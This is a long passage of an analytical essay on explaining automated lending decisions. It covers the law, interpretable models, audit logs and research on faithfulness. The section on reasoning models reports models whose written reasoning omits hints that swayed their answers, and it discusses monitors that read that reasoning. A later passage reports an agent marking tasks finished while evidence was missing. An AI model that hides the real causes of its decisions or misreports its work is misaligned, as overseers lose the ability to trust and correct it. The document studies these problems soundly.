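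The experiments also involved quick choices with little at stake. A loan officer working through a file with a written policy beside him has better clues to his own reasons than someone comparing faces. But the experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

### Whether AI is held to a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from such evidence that critics expect more openness from AI than people can provide. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, who opposes the argument, sets it out in two premises and a conclusion:

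1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The concern is therefore mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues say there should be a right to an explanation, but they object to demands to inspect a system's internal workings. They quote a committee of the British House of Lords, which said in 2018 that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be deployed unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They reply that nobody asks a judge for a description of her brain. If a woman stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her plans explain this better than the state of her neurons would.

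They think AI explanations should work at the same level, for example by listing how much each factor counted or by saying which change would have led to another result. An insurer giving the second kind of explanation might tell a driver that he would have qualified for its cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. The results on attribution in the previous section showed that this kind is much safer than a list of how much each factor counted.

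They also consider arguments for a double standard. One is that an algorithm may affect millions of people, but so may a supreme court, so they would match the standard to the stakes rather than to who decides. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes. They reply that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray. They do accept a stricter standard for AI if it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

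Babic and Cohen dispute the comparison between people and models. They agree that the law cannot demand real motives from judges, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But a simple model, such as a points scorecard, makes its real reasons available, so the excuse does not apply. They recommend using such models unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. They note that a model with three rules predicted reoffending in one Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for visible reasons.

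Their argument is a good reason for the bank to keep its scorecard if the neural network predicts defaults no better. It is weaker if the bank has good grounds for using a language model, because the real reasons for the model's decisions may be as hard to obtain as a judge's.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, reported in Young (2022), may explain part of the public's attitude. It suggests that people find algorithms more troubling because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

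The bank can give its neural network the same application twice with only the nationality changed, but it can't do that with a loan officer, who would remember the first application. Both sides say little about this difference. Such tests can provide evidence about the causes of AI decisions that isn't available for human ones, even when nobody understands the AI's mechanism. The first premise of the double-standard argument may therefore be true of the mechanism behind an AI decision but false of the main reasons for it.

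Existing rules also treat human and automated decisions more alike than the debate suggests. Regulation B applies to both kinds of credit decision. Its official interpretation requires that, when a person decides, the reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. The GDPR treats the two differently, but the concise explanation it requires for automated decisions is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

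### When an agency must give its real grounds

Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations*, argue that when lawyers ask why something happened, they usually want to know whether somebody behaved properly. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, a court asks what information she considered and how she reasoned, then compares her account with what a competent doctor would have done. The court is mainly asking for a justification. American administrative law also has a requirement about when the justification is given, and sometimes about whether it is honest.

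The condition about timing comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on principles that courts had developed about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the decision. The SEC's lawyers also defended the decision on the basis of the agency's experience, but the Court would not consider a ground that the agency had not used. As Babic and Cohen summarise the rule, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

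The SEC reconsidered the case, reached the same result, and this time gave its experience as the reason. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Nobody had to show that the SEC's experience, rather than a wish to win the case, had caused the second decision. The rule therefore requires only a recorded justification that the agency adopted as its own when it decided, not an account of what caused the decision.

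In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court went further. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court held that the evidence before him could reasonably support the decision. But emails and other documents showed that he had wanted the question since the start of his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department willing to request it. Five of the nine justices found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to his department. The government later dropped the question.

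Here the justification was sound but the causal account was false, as with the memo about the applicant's debts. The Court still did not require a complete account of why Ross acted. It said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones, and judges normally don't question officials about their thinking. Given the experiments on self-report, such questioning might not reveal much. The Court compared the stated reason with other records from the time and intervened because the mismatch was so large.

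If a federal agency used something like the loan agent, a memo that officials adopted when they made the decision would probably satisfy *Chenery*, but an explanation that the agency's lawyers computed during a lawsuit would not. If the logs showed that someone had told the agent to find grounds for a refusal before it read the file, the case would resemble the census case. I am less sure what a court would do if the only evidence against the memo were a rerun in which the stated reason made no difference to the decision. The judges in 2019 did not have that kind of evidence about causes. These rules bind federal agencies, so an applicant cannot use them against a private bank.

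### Influences that reasoning models leave out

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so its stated reasons appear not to be made up afterwards. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

The researchers asked each model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers corrected for changes that would have occurred by chance. They then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, it did so in 25% of these cases for Claude and 39% for R1. As in the psychology experiments, the researchers knew the cause and could compare it with the report.

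One of the improper hints gave the answer in the prompt and said that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. Claude's reasoning mentioned using this information 41% of the time, and R1's 19%. The loan agent might likewise be influenced by an applicant's nationality but write several paragraphs only about her debts. Longer reasoning is not a sign of a more complete account, since Claude's was longer on average when it left out the hint.

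Further training that rewarded correct answers to difficult problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. At that point, Claude acknowledged the hints in its reasoning in 28% of cases on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

The test used hints that a model can follow without writing out any steps. A model that has to add up a year of bank transactions to reach a decision, by contrast, may have to write down the intermediate totals. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to work out, and the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore a more trustworthy record of long calculations than of simple influences, but many of the influences that the law forbids, such as sex or nationality, are simple.

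Researchers also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict or detect a model's behavior from its reasoning. Reasoning can omit some causes of that behavior and still reveal that the model is cheating on a task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI researchers, reported that monitors generally did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

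This advantage may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable. That statement doesn't measure how often the text leaves out a real cause, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 25%. But it means that a bank cannot assume newer models produce more informative reasoning. In any case, the bank would see only OpenAI's summary, which won't mention nationality if the reasoning never does.

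A bank with access to a model's weights could use attribution graphs to look for an influence missing from the model's stated reasons, though these graphs leave much of the computation unexplained. Without that access, the bank has to change the suspected influence and see whether the answer changes, as Anthropic did.

### Retrieved, cited and used

The agent's memo also cites documents, and a citation is another kind of stated reason. The agent may cite two of the ten documents it retrieves, and different ones may have affected the recommendation. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) measures citation and influence separately. It uses HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each require facts from more than one text. HotpotQA's creators marked which texts contain the necessary facts.

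A small language model with three billion weights answered 7,405 questions. For each question, it received ten passages and gave at most two citations. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% on a measure of how well they matched the marked passages. The model therefore often cited the right passages but still got the answer wrong. Neither figure measures whether it used the passages it cited.

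To measure use, Faizan and Alharthi remove one passage, generate the answer again, and calculate

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer + 0.2 × change in the citations

The change in the answer is the share of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them. The change in the citations is the same share, calculated for cited sources instead of words. Suppose that after a bank statement is removed, the new memo and the original share six of their ten distinct words, and the new memo cites only the lending policy instead of both the policy and the statement. The changes are 0.4 and 0.5, so the statement's influence is (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.42.

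Faizan and Alharthi report the results for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly that both were American and cited exactly the two texts it should have. But the removal test classified only one of those texts as influential, along with seven of the eight passages the model did not cite. They call this the citation-influence gap, and suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

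The example shows how a gap could arise, but it is poor evidence of how large or common such gaps are. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test for the full set of questions because it needs about 11 runs per question instead of one. The classification rule also creates part of the gap. A passage counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, unless the median falls below a fixed minimum. So at least five of the ten passages normally count as influential, and since the model can cite only two, at least three of them go uncited whatever the model does.

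The scores in the example are also strangely high. Their mean was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been at least about 0.7. Removing even the cited passage that the test classified as weak therefore changed most of the output. On average, the new answers can have shared only about 4% of their words with the original. This may be because the formula compares words rather than meanings. "Yes" and "Both were American" share no words, so the formula would score them as completely different answers.

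The measure can also miss real influence. Removing a passage might lower the probability of a word from 90% to 60%, but a model that always picks the likeliest word would still write it. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge this limit and say that measuring such changes would require access to the model's probabilities. As with near-identical training records, removing passages one at a time fails when two of them contain the same fact, such as a missed payment listed in both the credit report and a bank statement.

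For a loan, the bank can avoid the problem of wording by recording only whether the recommendation changes. It should first run the agent several times on the full set of documents, because the recommendation may vary even when nothing has been removed. With ten documents, ten runs on the full set and ten with each document removed would total 110. Removing each of the 45 possible pairs, to find facts that appear in two documents, would take another 450 runs at ten per pair.

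## Systems designed to leave an evidence chain

The bank may need hundreds of reruns to find out which document affected its agent's decision, but it can tell why an applicant was refused under its scorecard without any reruns. Both systems are used to decide whether to lend, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the design rather than the task. The bank can choose a model that people can read directly, or keep a complex model and record everything that happens around it.

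### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should make important decisions with interpretable models, rather than use a model nobody can follow and build a second one to explain it. An interpretable model's form is restricted so that people can see how it reaches its results. The right restriction depends on the field. For data in tables, it often means using only a few inputs or rules.

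Rudin's main example is the three-rule model of reoffending that Babic and Cohen also cite. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS, a commercial system with similar accuracy, uses over 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one error. Anyone can also see the short model's faults, such as its use of sex, which American law forbids in lending. Rudin adds that COMPAS might itself be readable, so part of the problem is its owner's refusal to publish it.

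Rudin has two objections to separate explanation models. The first is that they can't match the original everywhere. Like Rao's theorem, this does not affect a tested statement about one refusal. The second is that a model can predict another model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A bank could make the same mistake by telling an applicant that her postcode counted against her when the network had used her income. It can avoid this by changing the postcode and rerunning the network.

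A readable model allows a person to adjust a score for a fact that has no entry on the form, which reruns do not allow. If a loan officer learns that an applicant's missed payment was her old bank's mistake, he can add back by hand the 10 points she lost for it. With a neural network, he would not know how far to adjust the score.

Rudin also offers a theory, which she does not claim to have proved, of why accurate simple models might be common. When data is limited, many models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. However, two equally accurate scorecards may produce different results for the same applicant. The bank can give exact reasons for either result, but it still has to justify its choice of scorecard.

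### How accurate readable models are

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one that she helped design won a prize.

That model was additive, as is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which appears in many recent comparisons. An EBM works like the scorecard, except that a training procedure draws a curve for each input instead of a committee awarding points. The score is the sum of the values on the curves, sometimes plus values from small tables for pairs of inputs. An applicant can read from the income curve whether earning more would help her, which she couldn't learn from a SHAP share of 0.11. If there are no tables for pairs, the clerk's method for finding the smallest sufficient reason on a scorecard also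 works on an EBM.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The EBM averaged 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees into a model too large to read, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM did especially well on those. The published averages imply that LightGBM beat the EBM by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets, a difference too small to matter to most banks. More compact models averaged 0.006 to 0.014 lower than the three leaders.

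A study of heart disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), found a similar result. The EBM scored 0.8430, and the best complex model, TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Very simple models can perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) tested logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, on seven datasets. On three of them, it scored 0.476, 0.224 and 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1, while XGBoost scored 0.942, 0.638 and 0.974. A decision tree made up most of the difference on two of those three. The paper's own design, a neural network that it classes as fully interpretable, scored within 0.07 of XGBoost on all seven.

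Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 79 that required a choice between two classes, as in lending, they found no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A bank therefore has to try several interpretable models before it decides that none is good enough. The study compared these models only with one another, so its results do not show how they perform against complex ones.

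They also found that methods that search for a very compact model take much longer to train. The method behind the three-rule model, for example, looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the software adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the software found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute by ruling out large groups of lists at once.

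Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A bank could get around such a ban by not searching hard for an interpretable model. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would be easier to enforce, and a supervisor could see how much accuracy the bank had gained by using a black box.

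### Images and free text

The argument is weaker for photographs, because a rule about a few pixels would be meaningless to people. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to classify it. The network may label a bird a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. However, training also determines what counts as similar, so a viewer can see which two heads the network matched but not whether colour or shape made them match.

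Free text is harder still. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models designed to be readable, groups the attempts under five design principles, such as dividing a model into distinct modules or tying its internal states to concepts people recognise. One of the largest attempts to use concepts is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that they labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a layer of concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next token is then an exact sum:

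score = contributions of the concepts + unexplained remainder

If the loan agent ran on such a model, the word "refuse" might get 2.1 points from a concept for debt, 0.4 from one for late payments and 0.5 from the remainder. The bank could turn off the debt concept and see whether the word changed.

This makes the last step readable, but not the large network that determines how active each concept is. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. They also warn that a concept can carry hidden information, so one labelled "sports" might also encode gender. A debt concept could encode nationality in the same way, and the sum would still be exact. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues present this as similarity rather than causation.

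The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Some of that gap may be due to Steerling-8B being trained with less computation. In the company's experiments, adding the concept layer carried a small penalty that stayed the same as training scaled up. The company compared Steerling-8B with other small models, so it is uncertain whether a leading model built this way would keep its abilities.

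### Following one loan through the log

If the bank wants an agent that reads documents and writes memos, it can still record what the agent does. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a free software library for such records. It has six types of event, and each event names the person, model or program responsible and links to the earlier events it depends on. The log for a refused loan might look like this:

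1. Source: the software registers the application form, the credit report, the bank statements and the lending policy in force that day.
2. Retrieval: the agent searches the policy for rules on existing debts. The log records the search and the passages it returned, including the 40% limit.
3. Transformation: a small program divides the applicant's monthly debt payments of €900 by her income of €2,000, which gives 45%.
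4. Inference: the language model writes the memo. The log stores the exact model version, the settings, the seed, the memo and the complete prompt, including anything the software added, such as the date.
5. Decision: the software enters a refusal and links it to the memo.
6. Attestation: a loan officer approves the refusal under her own name.

A reviewer can start from the refusal and follow the links back to the bank statements. The log also helps to show whether the officer seriously considered the case before signing. If she opened the file only eight seconds earlier, the bank would struggle to argue that she did.

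### Making changes visible

A bank that faces a complaint might be tempted to edit its log. AuditWeave makes this detectable with a hash, a code of fixed length computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. Each event's hash also covers the hash of the event before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(content of event *n*, position *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

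If someone changes the 45% in the third event to 48%, the event no longer matches its stored hash. If they recompute that hash, the fourth event still contains the old one, so they would have to recompute every later hash as well.

Nakrani measured a processing time of 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for a plain list without hashes. That is 93 times as long, but a loan with 30 events would still need less than a thousandth of a second. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In a test that edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, the software detected all 2,000 changes, which mostly confirms that the code implements the mathematics correctly.

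The hashes do not protect against somebody who controls the storage and recomputes the entire chain. Someone can also delete the last few events from a plain hash chain, because the shorter chain is still valid. The bank can prevent both by regularly sending its latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. Nakrani leaves this for future work.

A valid chain also doesn't prove that the entries are true. AuditWeave assumes that the software recorded events correctly, so hashing would not detect a false income figure. A link from the memo to a bank statement shows that the statement was in the prompt, but not whether it affected the recommendation. To test that, the bank has to rerun the agent without the statement, as in ProvenAI.

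The log can contain a document's hash in place of the document. If the bank keeps the document elsewhere, it can later show that nobody has altered it, and it can delete the document on request without breaking the chain. The hash then still shows that a particular document existed but cannot be used to restore it. Anyone could uncover a simple fact such as an income, however, by hashing every plausible amount in whole euros and looking for a match, so the bank should add a secret random number before hashing.

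### Turning the log into a letter

An applicant who is refused a credit card needs a few sentences of explanation rather than a log. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* describes how to produce them. Engineers write a database query and a sentence template. For each decision, the query finds the relevant records and the software fills in the template with the results. The researchers avoided generative AI for this step because it can produce untrue statements.

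The credit card example needed 34 sentences. A second example, about school places, needed 12 and took about two hours of work per sentence. That estimate is for experienced engineers and does not cover working out what the law requires or connecting the software to a real decision system.

One of the sentences tells the applicant that her credit score "was impacted by" certain records, such as a late payment. But the query behind it collects all the credit records from which the decision was derived, whether or not they made a difference, which is the same problem with lineage again. The method is not meant to explain how the scoring model works, though its designers suggest adding the results of a post-hoc method. Without those results, "we considered these records" would be more accurate.

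### Evidence retrieved and evidence that governed

An agent can rely on the wrong authority even when its log is complete. Suppose the bank's current policy and an abandoned draft both set the limit at 40%. An agent that cites the draft reaches the right result from a document that has no force. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) distinguishes the records an agent retrieves from those that govern the action, which must be in force, authoritative and applicable. The citations are sound if every cited record governs the action, and complete if they include every governing record the decision needs.

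Salas tested this on five invented office scenarios with 13 records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes. A small language model, Phi-4, went through each scenario three times. When it only retrieved records and chose an action, it chose correctly in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited a record that did not govern the decision. A second system, MATRIX, used an extra model call to judge which records applied and then stored the accepted ones. When it did this only for cases the model flagged as consequential, all 15 runs had the correct action and sound citations. When it did this for every case, it accepted an irrelevant exception in two runs.

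All six faulty runs came from the two scenarios in which no record governed. In the other three scenarios, the simple system's citations were sound every time. The experiment shows that a correct action can come with bad citations, but two scenarios are too few to show how often this happens. MATRIX also used 20% to 37% more model calls, and a simple system with a separate citation check might have done equally well.

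Other tests covered what happens after a decision. In one, the model marked a set of tasks as finished in all three runs although a required piece of evidence was missing. MATRIX kept the case open until the evidence arrived. In another, a privacy rule changed midway. MATRIX used its record of dependencies to repeat only the one affected task in each run, while the comparison system repeated all six. A bank that discovered an error in one version of its policy could use such a record to find every refusal that depended on that version.

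The most useful result is the failure of Salas's rule for detecting files with missing documents. The rule worked perfectly on the original scenarios. On 30 new files, prepared and assessed separately by AI agents, it stopped all 23 incomplete files but also all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a rule that blocks everything. Software can enforce a bank's definition of a complete application with perfect consistency even if the definition is wrong.

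MATRIX checks the justification for a decision, not its cause, so it could not reveal that an article about redundancies had caused the refusal.

### When the chain ends in "the tool said so"

An agent's log may trace a refusal to a tool that returned the words "high risk". Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that such a chain has no grounding if the tool is another language model. They use "semantic laundering" for the step in which a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and comes out with the status of an observation. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

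1. The system treats claims by the agent and results from its tools as the same type of statement.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides which claims it may assert, and statements generated by a language model can influence that decision.

They conclude from these that circular justification is inevitable. In their proof, the agent outputs the claim that a loan is too risky and passes it to a tool, which sends it to a second language model. The second model returns "high risk". The system records this answer as an observation and uses it to support the original claim, even though the model derived the answer from that claim.

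The argument fails if the tool is a plain database query. Suppose the agent queries the credit bureau's database about the applicant and finds a missed payment dated 14 April. That information came from outside the agent, and a reviewer can trace it to the lender that reported it. The reasoning is not circular, even if the record is wrong. A system whose only tools were such queries could satisfy all three assumptions without circularity, so the theorem must also assume a tool that generates claims. Romanchuk and Bondar recognise this, saying that the second assumption causes trouble only if the system admits results from tools that generate claims.

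They would label each tool as an observer (such as a database query or sensor), a computation (such as sorting) or a generator (such as a language model). Only the first two could supply observations. But a database may store a model's output. If the credit bureau returns a score of 0.61, the query accurately reports the score, but the score is a prediction. Each piece of information should therefore have its own label, as well as the tool that delivered it.

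The argument holds if the tool is another language model that receives only the agent's claim. A reviewer who asks what that model's answer was based on would learn only that it came from patterns in the model's weights. A better model would not help, since it would have no more evidence about the applicant.

The argument is weaker if the second model reads something new. Suppose that model is a tool that receives a scanned bank statement and returns "monthly debt payments: €900". This is still generated text, so Romanchuk and Bondar would not count it as an observation. But the bank statement is new evidence, and a loan officer can check the figure against it. The chain is sound if the log includes the bank statement as well as the tool's answer. If an outside company runs the tool and keeps its inputs secret, that evidence is missing because the company refuses to disclose it.

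### What each design provides and what it costs

| | Readable model, such as a scorecard or EBM | Language model with a concept layer | Agent with a full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Easy to keep, but the bank has to keep it | The same | Yes |
| Replay | Yes | Needs the same model and repeatable software | Needs the same model and repeatable software |
| Main reasons | Yes, exactly | Concept scores, with an unexplained remainder | Stated reasons and sources; reruns to test causes |
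| Mechanism | Yes | Only the last step | No |
| Training origin | Only by retraining, which is often practical | Similar texts, not causes | No |
| Accuracy | Little or no loss on many tables; unsuitable for free text | About 10% below similar models with more training | No direct loss, but bad rules can block good cases |
| Storage | A few numbers per decision | Prompts and outputs, plus an index of training texts | All documents, prompts and outputs |
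| Speed | Very fast to run, sometimes slow to train | Little extra work | Microseconds per event; more if a model checks the sources |
| Privacy | Only the entries on the form | Prompts and training texts may contain personal data | A detailed file on every applicant |

For the logged agent, privacy is a more serious problem than storage. If each application needs 5 megabytes, a bank with 100,000 applications a year adds 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. But that disk holds bank statements and employment details for 100,000 people, many of whom never became customers.

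The bank could also combine the designs by having the language model read the documents and fill in the form, then having a scorecard or an EBM make the decision. Nobody would know exactly how the model found the figure of €900, but the applicant could check it against her own statement, and everything after that would be simple arithmetic. News about her employer would no longer affect the decision unless the form had a line for it. The bank might lose some accuracy, which it could measure by testing both designs on past loans.

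## How the law treats a demand that cannot be met

If a bank relies on a language-model agent and then cannot explain a refusal, its lawyers may try an old argument:

1. The law cannot require the impossible.
2. Explaining this model is impossible.
3. The duty to explain it therefore lapses.

Both premises are open to challenge, and the conclusion does not follow even if they are true. Courts and regulators have responded to opaque systems in other ways, such as prohibiting some of them for certain decisions, shifting the burden of proof, restricting which designs may be used, or proposing to tolerate opacity under safeguards.

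### What the maxim excuses

The Roman jurist Celsus wrote that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible, and courts still apply the idea. In the South Wales facial recognition case, the court excused the police from studying facial data that had been deleted, but not from investigating the software for bias in other ways.

The bank also wants to keep using the agent without explaining the results. But a duty to explain automated decisions applies only to organisations that make them, and no law requires the bank to use the agent. Someone whose eyesight is too poor to pass a driving test is not at fault for failing it, but still may not drive. Similarly, the bank may be unable to explain the agent's decisions through no fault of its own, but it can have a scorecard or a loan officer decide instead.

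This answer works for future applications. If the agent refused an applicant in March and she asks for the reasons in May, the bank can no longer choose a different system for that decision. But it can decide her application again using a method it can explain. The new reasons would not explain the original refusal, so the bank might still be in breach, but she would have a decision she could understand and contest.

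### Impossibility of the bank's own making

Courts are reluctant to excuse people who caused the impossibility themselves. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company had rented a trawler that needed a licence for its type of net. The company operated five such trawlers, received only three licences, and assigned them to other boats. It then argued that it could not lawfully use the rented trawler and no longer had to pay for it. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Canada, held the company to the contract because its own choice had left that trawler without a licence.

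This rule comes from contract law and does not settle what a bank owes under data protection law, but its reasoning is easy to apply. A bank caused its own difficulty if it failed to record which model, prompt and policy documents it used, or if it replaced a readable model with an opaque one that predicted defaults no better. The excuse is more convincing if a fire destroyed both the log and a properly kept backup, or if no readable model could do the work. That may be true of reading bank statements, though the bank could still use a scorecard to make the lending decision.

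### Difficulty and absolute impossibility

EU law on state aid shows how strict a test of impossibility can be. If a government subsidises companies unlawfully, the European Commission normally orders it to recover the money. A government that fails to do so can defend itself in court only by showing that recovery was absolutely impossible. It cannot rely on legal, political or practical difficulties if it has taken no real steps to get the money back.

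*Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori* (2018) was about missing records. Italy had exempted church institutions and other non-commercial bodies from a property tax, including on some buildings where they carried on a business. The Commission found the exemption unlawful but did not order Italy to recover the aid, because the country's land registry and tax databases could not show which buildings were used for business. A private school challenged this, and the Court of Justice annulled that part of the decision. The judges held that recovery is absolutely impossible only if the difficulties are real and there is no alternative method, even for recovering part of the money. The Commission had not examined the alternatives. In 2023 it ordered Italy to recover the aid, and suggested that declarations for a later property tax could help to identify the buildings.

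The doctrine applies to governments and unlawful aid, but its two conditions are a good test of the bank's claim. Suppose the provider has withdrawn the model that refused the applicant, so the bank cannot replay the decision. This is a real difficulty, but the provider may still have the weights, the log may contain the figures in the memo, and a loan officer can check those figures against the bank's policy. The bank should try all of these before it pleads impossibility. The Court of Justice was similarly strict about data protection in the phone contract case, where it held that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain.

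### What exactly is impossible

Nobody can currently trace the full mechanism or training origin of a large language model's recommendation. But the GDPR and Regulation B require the main reasons, which the bank can often test by rerunning the model. If the bank lacks information that the provider has, the demand can be met, and the obstacle is the provider's refusal to share it.

If, even so, nobody can explain a particular refusal, the maxim might protect the bank from a penalty for failing to explain it, but it would not make the refusal valid. In *Banks*, the appeals court overturned the air traffic controllers' dismissals even though nobody could have recovered the missing urine samples.

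### Banning systems that revise their own rules

In France, an inability to explain can make an automated decision unlawful. A 2018 data protection law allowed public authorities to take individual decisions solely by algorithm. Its challengers objected that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would not know which rules had actually produced the decision. The French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC, but relied on several safeguards:

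- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, tell the person its main characteristics. If it cannot disclose the operating principles without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not decide solely by that algorithm.
- The person can appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. A judge can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
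- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

The Council also required the authority to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed her case. It concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

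An authority therefore may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot or will not explain how the algorithm works, even when a secret justifies withholding the operating principles. The Council did not have to consider whether explaining a self-revising algorithm was impossible, because an authority can always decide in some other way.

The Court of Justice reached a similar result for air travel in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to pass on booking data so that national passenger information units can look for people linked to terrorism or serious crime. According to the court's press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, a unit may compare the bookings with databases of people and objects the authorities are looking for, or assess them against pre-determined criteria. The judges held that "pre-determined" rules out a self-learning system that can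 change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the judges were also worried about opacity. If nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, she may have no effective way to challenge the result. A 2023 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog adds that the judges wanted decisions to be transparent enough for people to decide whether to go to court.

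Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment prohibits. Some read it as effectively banning machine learning for this purpose. Another article on the same blog, Verfassungsblog (2023), describes the passage as ambiguous and interprets it as allowing machine learning under very strict conditions.

Part of the difficulty is that self-revision and opacity are found in different systems. A scorecard whose points a program updates every night is easy to read, but it changes its own rules. The bank's small neural network is opaque, but its weights don't change after training. A ban on self-revision would prohibit the scorecard and allow the network, while a ban on opacity would do the opposite. The bank could largely fix the scorecard's problem by saving every version and having an employee approve each change before it takes effect, but these precautions would not make the network easier to understand.

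### Shifting the burden of proof

Another approach leaves the system in use but changes who loses the case when evidence is missing. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive eases this burden when a manufacturer withholds evidence or when the evidence is too hard to interpret, with different rules for each situation.

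Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes under Article 10(2) that the product was defective.

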